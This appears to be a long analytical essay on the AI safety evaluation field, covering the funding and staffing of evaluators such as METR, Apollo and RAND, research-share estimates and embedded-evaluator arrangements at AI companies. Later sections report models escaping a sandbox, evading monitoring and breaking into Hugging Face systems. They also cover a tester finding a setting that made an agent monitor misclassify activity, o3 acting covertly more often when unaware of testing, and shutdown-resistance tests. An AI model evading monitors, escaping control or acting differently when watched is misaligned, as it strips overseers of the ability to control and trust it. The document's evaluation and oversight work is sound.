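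The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, hires outside organizations for some of its expertise. METR has a contract to help the office work out how to assess the risk of losing control of a model. METR describes the contract as a small part of its income, so it does not make the EU a major funder of independent evaluators.

### METR, Apollo and the newer evaluators

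The ARC project that became METR started in 2022, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, and split off as an independent non-profit in December 2023. Its first large sum came in 2024, when the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED, raised about $38 million for Canary. Canary is a joint effort by METR and the research organisation RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), about $17 million of the money was for METR, which leaves roughly $21 million for RAND.

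RAND is much older than the specialist evaluators and studies all kinds of policy. Its president, Jason Matheny, says in RAND's *Canary* that the project is RAND's first chance to assess frontier systems during development. In September 2025 Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $10 million over three years for the same work, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. These gifts are large by the standards of AI safety research, but the Audacious grant for both organisations together is less than half of what the British institute receives in a year.

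METR says it has never taken money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It relies on foundations such as Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences, pooled funds, and individual donors, several of them from the trading firm Jane Street. The companies do give METR "significant" free use of their models. Testing a strong model over long tasks is expensive, so this saves METR money, but a company could stop providing it. METR also lists the British institute as a supporter, so adding up the budgets of all the evaluators would count some money twice.

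METR's website lists 25 technical staff and seven people in operations, besides its leadership and policy staff. Its technical team is at most about a quarter the size of the British institute's. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, mentions recruits from leading doctoral programmes, contractors who became full-time employees, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another non-profit. The recruits from doctoral programmes may not have worked in AI safety before, and they are a loss to mitigation research only if they would otherwise have gone into it.

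Two of METR's better-known researchers moved from neighbouring work. Ajeya Cotra had worked at Open Philanthropy, which funds much of the field. Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, where he studied how to keep control of models that might be misaligned. His move may have changed the purpose of his work more than its subject, because METR now also studies a similar question, whether companies could detect and contain an AI system that acted against their wishes. A critic could still reasonably call the move a loss to mitigation.

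Apollo Research began in 2023. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, was a fellow at MATS, which trains newcomers in AI safety research, and has said that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

Other newcomers specialize. Active Site, which ran most of the novice laboratory trial, and SecureBio work on biology. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which focuses on how outside audits of AI companies should work. A group like AVERI probably fits the auditor's role in the White House accord better than a team that builds tests for hacking, though the companies now looking for auditors may need both kinds of expertise.

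### Teams inside the companies

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023, two months before it published its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and the evaluation researchers at Google DeepMind do similar work.

Companies can pay much more than governments. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus shares, nearly three times the British institute's top salary for staff below its senior leaders, though the two jobs aren't equivalent. Evaluators who receive shares in the company they work for also have a financial stake in the products they assess.

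Companies also buy tests from specialists, so even an exact headcount of their own teams would miss part of their evaluation work. A count of the Frontier Red Team would leave out Dyno Therapeutics and the outside experts who rated Mythos 5.1. In July 2024 Anthropic also invited outside organisations to propose new evaluations, including tests for the safety levels in its policy, and offered to fund them. A group that accepted would be paid by a company whose models its tests might show to be dangerous. METR does not take money from companies, which rules out this arrangement for it.

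### Open Philanthropy's two calls for tests

Philanthropic money has paid for tests as well as organisations. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked for proposals for benchmarks of AI agents, models that pursue complex goals with little supervision. Evaluators soon used some of the resulting benchmarks to look for catastrophic risks, though the call was not limited to those. Before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI released o1, the British and American institutes tested both models on LAB-Bench, which covers laboratory biology, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

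When Open Philanthropy issued a second call in early 2025, it was worried that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role that policy had given them. It saw three shortcomings:

- The existing benchmarks were too easy and covered too few risks. Open Philanthropy wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, meaning that a strong result would be compelling evidence that the model could cause serious harm.
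- Researchers understood too little about how capabilities grow. They could measure what a model did on the day of the test, but they couldn't say how much better it would do with improved prompting, tools or further training, or what the next model would be able to do.
- Outside evaluators had limited access to models, and Open Philanthropy expected this to get worse as companies tightened their security.

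Open Philanthropy offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million, lasting six months to two years, for work on any of these problems. A $5 million grant would equal half of the American institute's annual budget. Anyone could apply, including people who wanted to start a new organisation, though for-profit companies faced a higher bar. Applicants began with a short expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks.

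The conditions for a benchmark grant were more demanding.

| Criterion | What the applicant had to show |
|---|---|
| Relevance to catastrophe | The test measures an ability that a plausible route to global catastrophe depends on, such as automating AI research, undermining human oversight or carrying out a whole cyberattack |
| Agents | The model has to break a complex task into steps and carry them out without guidance |
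| Validity | High and low scores correspond to high and low performance in the real world |
| Difficulty | The tasks challenge the world's best human experts, and probably take them days or longer |
| Scientific practice | The researchers document their set-up, keep some test questions private and check whether models do better on the published ones |

Open Philanthropy preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to tests of general ones, such as programming. It encouraged applicants to build on Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, and to compare models with both professionals and novices. Each of these preferences makes a test more informative but more expensive. Paying experts to spend several days on each task, for instance, quickly uses up a small grant.

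The difficulty criterion was a response to rapid improvement in models. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of the very hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath when it came out, but OpenAI's o3 then solved 25%. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, rose from 56% to 87.7%, compared with an average of 69.7% for people with doctorates. Parts of LAB-Bench were already close to saturation, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten humans in two of its five categories.

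In early 2025, requiring tasks that take an expert several days seemed a demanding criterion for a benchmark. By the spring of 2026, METR's progress report found that AI agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse on tasks that required stealth, strategic judgement or anticipating an opponent. A benchmark that met the 2025 criterion with ordinary programming tasks could therefore have become too easy before a two-year grant ran out, while one that required outwitting a human defender would probably have stayed difficult for longer.

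Open Philanthropy also invited research on the tests themselves. Its questions included whether someone could train a model to do badly on a dangerous-capability test without anyone noticing, whether cheap tests could predict the results of expensive ones, and how to measure the human effort that goes into eliciting a model's best performance. This research produces no new score for any model, so a count of evaluations would leave it out, even though the people doing it are evaluators.

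### Fellowships and their mentors

Newcomers often need a mentor before an evaluator will hire them, and MATS is one of the main programmes that provide mentors. In its summer 2026 programme, fellows worked with an established researcher for 12 weeks and received $15,000, housing and $12,000 for computing. About three quarters of fellows receive a funded extension of six to twelve months. By the time applications for that programme opened, MATS had trained 446 fellows over four years. It estimated that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field, including Apollo.

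About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS cohort, and MATS made roughly 120 offers, about one for every 18 applicants. A single cohort is nearly five times the size of METR's listed technical staff. If even a quarter of the fellows in each cohort went into evaluations, they could noticeably enlarge that part of the field within a couple of years.

MATS fellows apply to particular mentors and usually work on a project in the mentor's area, so the programme's choice of mentors largely decides how many places go to evaluations. Its mentors have come from METR, Apollo, RAND, the British institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood. The mentor's employer may also affect where a fellow goes next. Fellows who work with Anthropic's mentors often end up at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI. When MATS asked its alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical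 skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

The figures that MATS has published don't show what share of its places and alumni went to evaluations each year, so they can't show whether that share rose after 2023 or has fallen since. The 2025 survey, which had 123 respondents, recorded types of employer, not areas of research. An alumnus at Anthropic could be testing models, building safeguards or doing neither. The employer categories also overlap. In the most recent cohort, 94% of the 18 respondents counted as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% as working at a frontier lab. MATS also warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer.

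MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists seven tracks for winter 2027, none of them devoted to evaluations. The largest is the empirical track, for people who run experiments on models, and its methods include evaluations, interpretability, control and red-teaming. One of the track's streams (a mentor or group of mentors with a shared topic) concentrates on dangerous-capability tests in biology, chemistry and materials science, but it also works on monitoring. AVERI's mentors are in the policy track.

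Four of the empirical track's 34 streams are named after Apollo or the British institute. They cover control, alignment red-teaming, monitoring and the science of scheming, the study of how a model might come to pursue hidden aims. In the monitoring stream, MATS fellows will help Apollo train systems that watch AI agents for signs of scheming. A survey that sorted alumni by employer would count these fellows as evaluators, although they would be building a safeguard.

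## How large the shift was, in people and papers

The most detailed public headcount of AI safety researchers is in Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025). McAleese listed the organisations known to do technical AI safety research, estimated how many full-time equivalents each had (one FTE is one person's full-time work), and gave each organisation a single category, such as interpretability or "evals".

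McAleese's list has 67 active organisations with 604 FTEs. It classifies three of them as evals organisations and dates all three to 2023. The British AI Security Institute has 50 FTEs, METR has 31 and Apollo Research has 19, which together make up about 17% of the technical field. Evals is the third-largest category, behind interpretability with 122 FTEs and a miscellaneous group with 190.

### Evaluators inside the companies

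The 17% leaves out everyone who does evaluations at an AI company. McAleese puts each organisation in one category, so all 40 people counted at Anthropic fall under interpretability, including any who work on its Frontier Red Team. Google DeepMind's 30 are in the miscellaneous group, and OpenAI's 15 and Meta's five come under the safety of language models. The survey therefore counts none of these 90 company researchers as evaluators, though some of them must be.

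The share depends on how many of those 90 are really evaluators.

| Assumption about the 90 company researchers | Evaluators in total | Share of 604 |
|---|---|---|
| None does evaluations (the survey's own coding) | 100 | 17% |
| The same proportion does evaluations as in the rest of the field | about 118 | 19% |
| Half do evaluations | 145 | 24% |

Half is probably too high an estimate of the share of AI companies' safety staff who work on testing. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly overview of the field, lists the safety teams at each company. Anthropic has 13, of which two (Alignment Evals and the Frontier Red Team) clearly work on testing and a third, Alignment Stress-Testing, arguably does. Google DeepMind has seven. One of them handles evaluations along with threat models and the company's safety framework, and another divides its time between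 control and alignment tests. The lists don't include team sizes, but unless the testing teams are unusually large, the share is probably closer to a fifth or a third.

The company headcounts are also uncertain. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and called the number for each organisation an "intuitive guess". One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, and another was surprised that the figures for it and Anthropic were so small. McAleese replied that the figures might be underestimates, and that many other staff might work on safety some of the time. If the companies had 180 safety researchers and half of them did evaluations, the share would be 27%.

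Correcting other mistakes would lower the share. McAleese counts all 50 technical staff at the British institute as evaluators, although the institute also does research on alignment, control and safeguards. If 20 of them worked on those areas instead, and no company researchers did evaluations, the share would fall to 13%.

The evaluators RAND, SecureBio and Active Site don't appear in the survey. A separate table of non-technical organisations lists the American government institute, with ten people, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a British research centre, with 25. One of the centre's staff, commenting on another copy of the survey, guessed that only about a quarter of the 25 did work relevant to the risks of very advanced AI, and that much of this work was technical evaluation and benchmarking. These numbers are small, and adding them would change the share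 by only a few points.

In autumn 2025, probably between an eighth and a quarter of the people at organisations known for technical AI safety were working on evaluations. That range comes from varying the assumptions by hand, so it has no statistical meaning, but only quite odd assumptions would give a share outside it. Even if all 90 company researchers worked only on evaluations, the share would be 31%.

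### How fast the number of evaluators grew

McAleese's survey is much less useful for measuring growth, because it counts every organisation at its present size in each year since its founding. Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, is counted as having 30 safety researchers every year since then. A reader who was in the field in 2015 objected that the survey's total for that year, about 50, was too high and that the true number was probably 30 at most, and McAleese agreed. Overcounting the early years makes growth look slower than it was, so the survey's estimate of 21% a year for technical researchers is probably too low.

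The method puts the number of evaluators at zero in 2022 and at 100 from 2023 onward. But Barnes's project at ARC was already running in 2022, and neither METR nor the British institute reached its 2025 size in its first year.

Most of the people at new evaluation organisations in McAleese's 2025 survey were at ones founded in 2023, the year of the Bletchley summit and the first company frameworks. Organisations founded that year employed 136 of the technical researchers in the survey, 100 of them at the three evaluators. Organisations founded in 2024 and 2025 employed another 107. The survey labels none of these organisations as evals, and 57 of their researchers work at interpretability organisations such as Goodfire. A few of the newer organisations are effectively evaluators. Palisade Research, for example, is classed as AI security but has tested whether models resist being shut down.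 Even so, later growth in evaluations must have come mainly from existing organisations hiring more people.

Arb's yearly reviews give rough counts of evaluators for the same period. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023) counted 13 at ARC and about 50 elsewhere. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) counted "100+". That would be growth of about 60% or more in a year, while the whole field grew by perhaps 20 or 25%. The 2025 review doesn't show whether this growth continued, because it lists "100+" for capability evaluations and spreads the other evaluators over eleven new entries.

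Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, said in *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed* that dangerous-capability evaluations had become a major focus of companies, governments and other researchers. An anonymous contributor to the same piece also saw more people working on defences against jailbreaks, partly because of the companies' scaling policies.

There doesn't seem to be a comparable headcount for 2026, but the British institute now has more than 100 technical staff, as many as McAleese counted at all three evaluators together. If METR and Apollo stayed the same size and everyone else in the technical field grew by 21%, the share of evaluators would have risen from 17% to about 20%. Part of that increase may not be real, since McAleese's count of 50 for the institute could have been too low.

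### Counting papers instead

Arb's 2025 review counts research output, so it doesn't have to give a whole company one label. Its team collected more than 3,000 links to papers and blog posts, mostly from the year to 30 November 2025, sorted about 800 of them into research agendas, and put the agendas into larger groups. "White-box" work, mostly interpretability, studies the inside of a model. "Black-box" work tries to understand or control a model through its behaviour and training, and includes most of what people in this dispute call mitigation research. Arb gave evaluations their own group because they had grown so "massive".

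The table adds up Arb's entries in each group. The last column is the sum of the lowest FTE estimates for entries that have one.

| Group | Papers | Share of papers | Lowest FTE estimates, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 183 | 24% | 361 |
| White-box | 202 | 26% | 384 |
| Black-box | 222 | 29% | 311 |
| All other agendas | 165 | 21% | 86 |

By this count, evaluations accounted for almost a quarter of the papers, which is at the top of the range from McAleese's survey. But the category is broad. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), divides the 183 evaluations papers into twelve entries, the largest by far being "Various Redteams", with 57. Another 20 are miscellaneous tests of properties such as honesty and flattery. Other entries cover deception (13), models' awareness of themselves and their situation (11), models that deliberately underperform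 (9), and scheming (7).

Only four entries are mainly about dangerous capabilities: general capability tests (34 papers), autonomy (13), biological and chemical weapons (6) and self-replication (3). Together they contain 56 papers, or 7% of the total. Someone could use the same website to argue that a quarter of safety research is evaluations or that dangerous-capability testing is a small niche.

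Some of the 56 don't measure danger. Arb includes METR's study of whether AI made experienced programmers faster, an experiment in which Claude ran a small shop, and a funding announcement from Open Philanthropy. The lists also contain repeats. Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models, appears once under capability tests and twice under red-teaming.

The bigger problem is that the 56 leave out many tests of whether a model can help a criminal or a terrorist. Arb set out to review work on AI systems that cause harm unintentionally, so it excluded misuse. None of the twelve entries is about hacking, which is a large part of what the British institute tests. Some evaluators also put much of their work in system cards or in private reports to a company or a government, rather than in papers. The 7% is therefore probably too low as a share of effort, though there is no good way to say by how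 much.

Studies that test a mitigation are the hardest to classify. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* examines a training method meant to stop models from acting covertly. It is listed under both scheming and red-teaming, so it counts twice in the evaluations total. A stricter reader could classify it as mitigation research and subtract it both times. Removing the whole red-teaming entry, on the grounds that much of it helps engineers repair safeguards, would leave 126 evaluations papers, or 16% of the original total.

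### Why the two headcounts don't match

Arb's FTE estimates are hard to reconcile with McAleese's. The lowest figures for Arb's evaluations entries add up to 361 people, more than three times the 100 in the survey. That would be 60% of the whole technical field as McAleese counts it, which is implausible.

Double counting explains some of the gap. Arb warns that people can appear under several agendas. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, for example, is named under capability tests, situational awareness and scheming, and METR appears in the entries for capability, autonomy and progress towards human-level AI. Adding up the entries therefore overstates the number of people involved.

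But double counting could explain the whole gap only if the average evaluator appeared in three or four entries. Arb also counted a wider group of people. McAleese counted people at organisations known for AI safety, plus a few university groups. Arb started from papers, so it included academics who wouldn't call themselves safety researchers and may spend only part of their time on the subject. Its entry on deception tests, for instance, lists Harvard and Carnegie Mellon among the funders.

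Arb's interpretability count is inflated in much the same way. Its lowest estimates for white-box work add up to 384 people, also about three times McAleese's figure of 122, so the ratio of evaluations to interpretability work is more believable than either total. McAleese's survey has 82 evaluators for every 100 interpretability researchers, and Arb's has 94 for every 100 white-box researchers. Among Arb's papers, the ratio is 91 to 100. Evaluations are slightly smaller than interpretability by all three measures, but moving 12 of Anthropic's 40 researchers from interpretability to evaluations would reverse the order in McAleese's survey.

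The comparison with mitigation depends much more on who is counted. Arb estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting models during and after training until they behave as intended. Most of them are on ordinary product teams at AI companies, and the table above leaves them out because the individual entries have no FTE figure. Evaluations account for 32% of the summed estimates without them and 22% with them. Safety researchers disagree about whether to count them. Some regard this work as the main way that models become safer, while others think it makes models better behaved without solving the problems that worry them most.

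### Wider definitions of the field

A share also depends on what counts as AI safety at all, and the totals differ enormously.

| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Arb Research | Selected papers and posts in one year, to November 2025 | about 800 |

The 2026 sources search much more broadly. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of events, grants and papers that runs to June 2026, searched a large preprint server for safety-related phrases and found 3,813 different papers from 2025 alone. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* followed citations from about 350 known papers and found close to 4,000 published since 2020. ETO's *AI safety*, from a data project at Georgetown University, counts 11,829 articles with American authors between 2019 and 2024 and puts them at 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide.

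Dividing Arb's 183 evaluations papers by any of these larger totals would understate their share, because a wider search would also find more evaluations papers. The share might well still be smaller, since many academics who work on fairness or robustness have never tested a model for dangerous capabilities. The figures of 17% and 24% describe a fairly small community of people who worry about severe risks from advanced AI, not everyone who works on making AI safe.

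Paper counts suggest much faster growth than headcounts do. In the *Genealogy* dataset, the yearly number of safety papers rose more than fourfold, from 890 in 2023 to 3,813 in 2025. The number of researchers at safety organisations can't have grown nearly as fast, so many of the new papers must come from elsewhere, or from people who now use the word "safety" for work they would have done anyway. The dataset has no equally reliable series for evaluations. Its author warns that keyword counts for single topics are noisy and that the phrase "dangerous capabilities", for example, brings in irrelevant papers.

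Its figures for money are more specific, but they also depend heavily on how funding is labelled. The dataset lists $96.7 million in grants and government budgets for evaluations, nearly all from 2024 and 2025 and none earlier, which is 14% of the $680 million assigned to particular topics. The £100 million (about $125 million) that the British government gave its original taskforce is listed under "field-building". Counting it as evaluations funding would raise the share to 33%. Some of the money is spread over several years, such as Canada's five-year budget of $36.5 million. The evaluations total also excludes the $38 million that the Audacious Project raised for METR and RAND.

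Grants are an even worse guide to the balance between evaluations and other research. Interpretability received only about $1 million by the same count, because companies and investors pay for most of it. Evaluations received more than 90 times as much grant money as interpretability, though slightly fewer people work on them.

### Why a share can't show oversupply

Evaluations have not taken over technical safety research, since on any plausible assumption at least two thirds of the people in McAleese's survey work on something else. But the number of people working on evaluations grew from a handful to roughly 100 or 200 in about three years, so they are not a fringe activity either.

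The rest of the field didn't shrink as the number of evaluators grew. McAleese's earlier estimate for 2022 was 300 technical researchers and 100 people in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The 2025 figures are about 600 and 500. Technical research grew by about 200 people even without counting 100 evaluators, and non-technical work grew fivefold. The two estimates come from different lists of organisations, so the exact increases are doubtful, but a large fall in either kind of work would be hard to miss.

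Critics of evaluations can accept all this, because their complaint is about what the people doing evaluations would otherwise have done. The survey puts a rough limit on that loss. If all 100 people at the three evaluation organizations had joined other technical research instead, the rest of the field would have been 20% larger. That would be a considerable gain, but the estimate assumes that all of them would have stayed in AI safety. It also treats researchers as interchangeable, though losing five people who could have led new mitigation teams might matter more than losing 50 who could have joined existing ones.

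A field with 17% of its people in evaluations could have too many or too few, depending on what the next researcher would add. It has too many if companies and governments would learn little from another test and a mitigation team could use the same person well. But if companies are releasing models based on tests that can't detect the dangers in question, the field needs more evaluators. It could also have too many people writing quiz-like benchmarks and too few running laboratory trials at the same time.

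## How demand and access shaped what evaluators studied

Governments and companies influenced what evaluators studied by asking for some tests and not others, and companies also controlled what outsiders could see. Contracts, announcements and the evaluators' own accounts document part of this influence. The rest is an inference from how closely the research followed the requirements. Evaluators such as METR helped design those requirements, so the influence probably ran in both directions.

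### Which risks got tests first

Work on autonomy began before any government asked for it, because Barnes's team at ARC was worried about AI escaping human control. Official demand better explains the early attention to biology, chemistry and hacking. The Bletchley declaration and the American executive order both named biology and hacking, and companies then set thresholds for those two areas.

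Those subjects also suited the people who wanted the tests. An attack with a pathogen or on a power grid is a matter of national security, so governments already employed specialists in both. Evaluators could compare a model's performance with that of a novice or a professional, which is much harder for a risk like the slow erosion of public trust. Companies also had a practical reason to seek outside help. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, considers third-party assessment particularly useful when a model is near a capability threshold, and in specialised or classified areas where the developer may lack data or expertise. Demand therefore probably steered the research, but this evidence does not prove that evaluators would otherwise have chosen different risks.

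Deception is a better-documented case. Apollo chose the subject itself, but its customers influenced what it produced. Apollo Research (2024) describes a demonstration, made for the Bletchley summit, in which a language model under pressure strategically deceived its user. The British institute also contracted Apollo to build tests for deception. By May 2024, Apollo was working on a scaling policy for deceptive models, similar to the ones companies had written for weapons and hacking.

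Risks with no threshold probably received less attention. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi (*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026) that many evaluations don't measure how often a model writes software with security holes. Some evaluators do work on everyday harms. The non-profit Transluce, for instance, studies child safety and manipulation.

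Nobody seems to have counted tests by type of risk, so it's unclear how much some risks have been neglected. Thresholds aren't the only reason evaluators study a risk, as the long alignment assessment in the Mythos 5.1 system card shows.

Companies have since become more explicit about what they want from outsiders. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published four areas for safety assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication. The assessments OpenAI arranged two months later all covered alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and none covered biology. This is a documented case of a company steering evaluators, although towards something many of them had wanted to study for years.

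### Why outsiders tested the finished model

The first company frameworks scheduled tests throughout training but left most of that work to the companies' own staff. Outsiders typically received a nearly finished model through an API (an online connection for sending it questions), according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the research centre GovAI. The timing of outside tests therefore depended more on access than on any theory of when danger begins.

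In Congress, too, virtually every AI bill was about evaluating models before public release, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary from May 2026. The AI Security Institute has described a more sophisticated schedule, with new tests whenever a model beats the previous best during training, gains an important tool, or becomes more capable because of someone else's research.

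For some risks, the finished model is the right thing to test. A would-be terrorist who can't steal a model has to wait for its release, and will then get the version with safeguards. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a model that might itself misbehave, because the company's staff may use it for months before anyone else does. METR made this point in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, warning that a model in internal use could sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers, and that testing before release doesn't catch misbehaviour during training.

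OpenAI had roughly this kind of incident in July 2026, when models in internal testing escaped from their restricted environment, evaded the company's monitoring and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published that September, argues that no test of the final version could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

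Apollo gives three reasons for testing earlier and with more access. Some of the worst risks arise inside the company, where a misaligned model might launch an unauthorised copy of itself or tamper with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's monitors and procedures, which an outsider can't examine by questioning the model. And models increasingly recognise when they are being tested (evaluation awareness) and may behave better as a result.

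Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The Hugging Face incident is still strong evidence that pre-release testing misses something important, but weaker evidence that outsiders would have prevented the break-in, because they would have had to look at the right system at the right time.

Limited access also restricted the methods evaluators could use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with ordinary access can't run this experiment, because it requires rewriting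 the model's reasoning partway through. Apollo could run it only because it was working with OpenAI.

### Moving evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who usually works in an AI company's offices, with access close to an employee's. Governments have long placed inspectors similarly in banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses, though those inspectors have legal powers. An embedded evaluator's access depends on an agreement with the company.

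METR tried the arrangement first, in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. Wiblin (2026), who interviewed METR for a podcast, said the tester had to imagine being an evil Claude and work out how to launch a rogue AI inside the company. The tester found that changing a single setting made Anthropic's systems misclassify its own agents' activity, so the monitor was much less likely to check it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. The tester also found fairly simple ways to disable or trick the monitor, though AI agents weren't yet reliable enough to carry out these attacks alone.

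The second attempt followed the Hugging Face incident. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August, trying to work out what the models had done. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues consider both engagements valuable but narrow.

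The companies made much larger promises in September 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors did the same. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without agreeing to host evaluators.

On 18 September more than 100 people signed an open letter setting out what would make such arrangements credible. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

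- Evaluators should be independent of the company, keep editorial control, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each company should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with only limited and temporary redactions, and speak directly to the company's board.
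- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding should be secure enough to survive them.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

The letter's signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. Many others came from organisations that might carry out evaluations, such as Transluce, SecureBio and METR, so the letter was partly a statement of the terms evaluators wanted to work under.

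Anthropic's arrangement with METR started in October. METR staff have employee-like access and will publish their risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR has six people at Anthropic, using company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings.

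*Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four organisations that OpenAI chose in November. Each has a different task and different terms. The table draws on OpenAI's descriptions, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and on announcements by two of the evaluators, Apollo Research (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026) and Transluce (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

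| Evaluator | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |
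| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the run and the access that OpenAI has agreed to |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without pay; Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |

Critics soon compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Transluce wrote that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

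OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI picked good evaluators, but he sees the pilots as a retreat from what Altman pledged, which seems fair given the published terms.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is especially awkward for Transluce, because supporters of embedding want outsiders to examine models before release, and Transluce's public report is allowed to cover only released models. But the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce can also tell the public what access it requested and was refused, and whether OpenAI's redactions affected its conclusions.

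Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a more basic objection in its title and asks how to ensure that the results of this access are useful. When Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, made the related point that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

A METR report published in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows why they might be right. METR used extensive private information to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. METR could publish its main conclusions about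 risk and list what it had to leave out, but readers can't check most of the reasoning.

Embedding also changes what evaluators have time to study. Few organisations are qualified to do it, and Charnock and colleagues expect that some may have to move staff from pre-release tests and research. Embedding six people at Anthropic is a large commitment for an organisation of METR's size. The companies' invitations may therefore determine much of what the best-known evaluators work on in 2027, even if nobody tells them what to conclude.

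### Can evaluators who need permission be independent?

When readers can't see the evidence, they have to trust the evaluator. Critics of METR argue that it is too close to the companies to deserve that trust.

Gyges (2026) makes the fullest version of this case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, and answers the title question "No". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. METR has only about 35 employees to examine a company with thousands, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, which Gyges finds especially misleading because a bank can't dismiss its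 regulator.

In September 2026, Curi reported in Axios that some White House officials and AI executives had similar doubts. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR. Some critics object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety.

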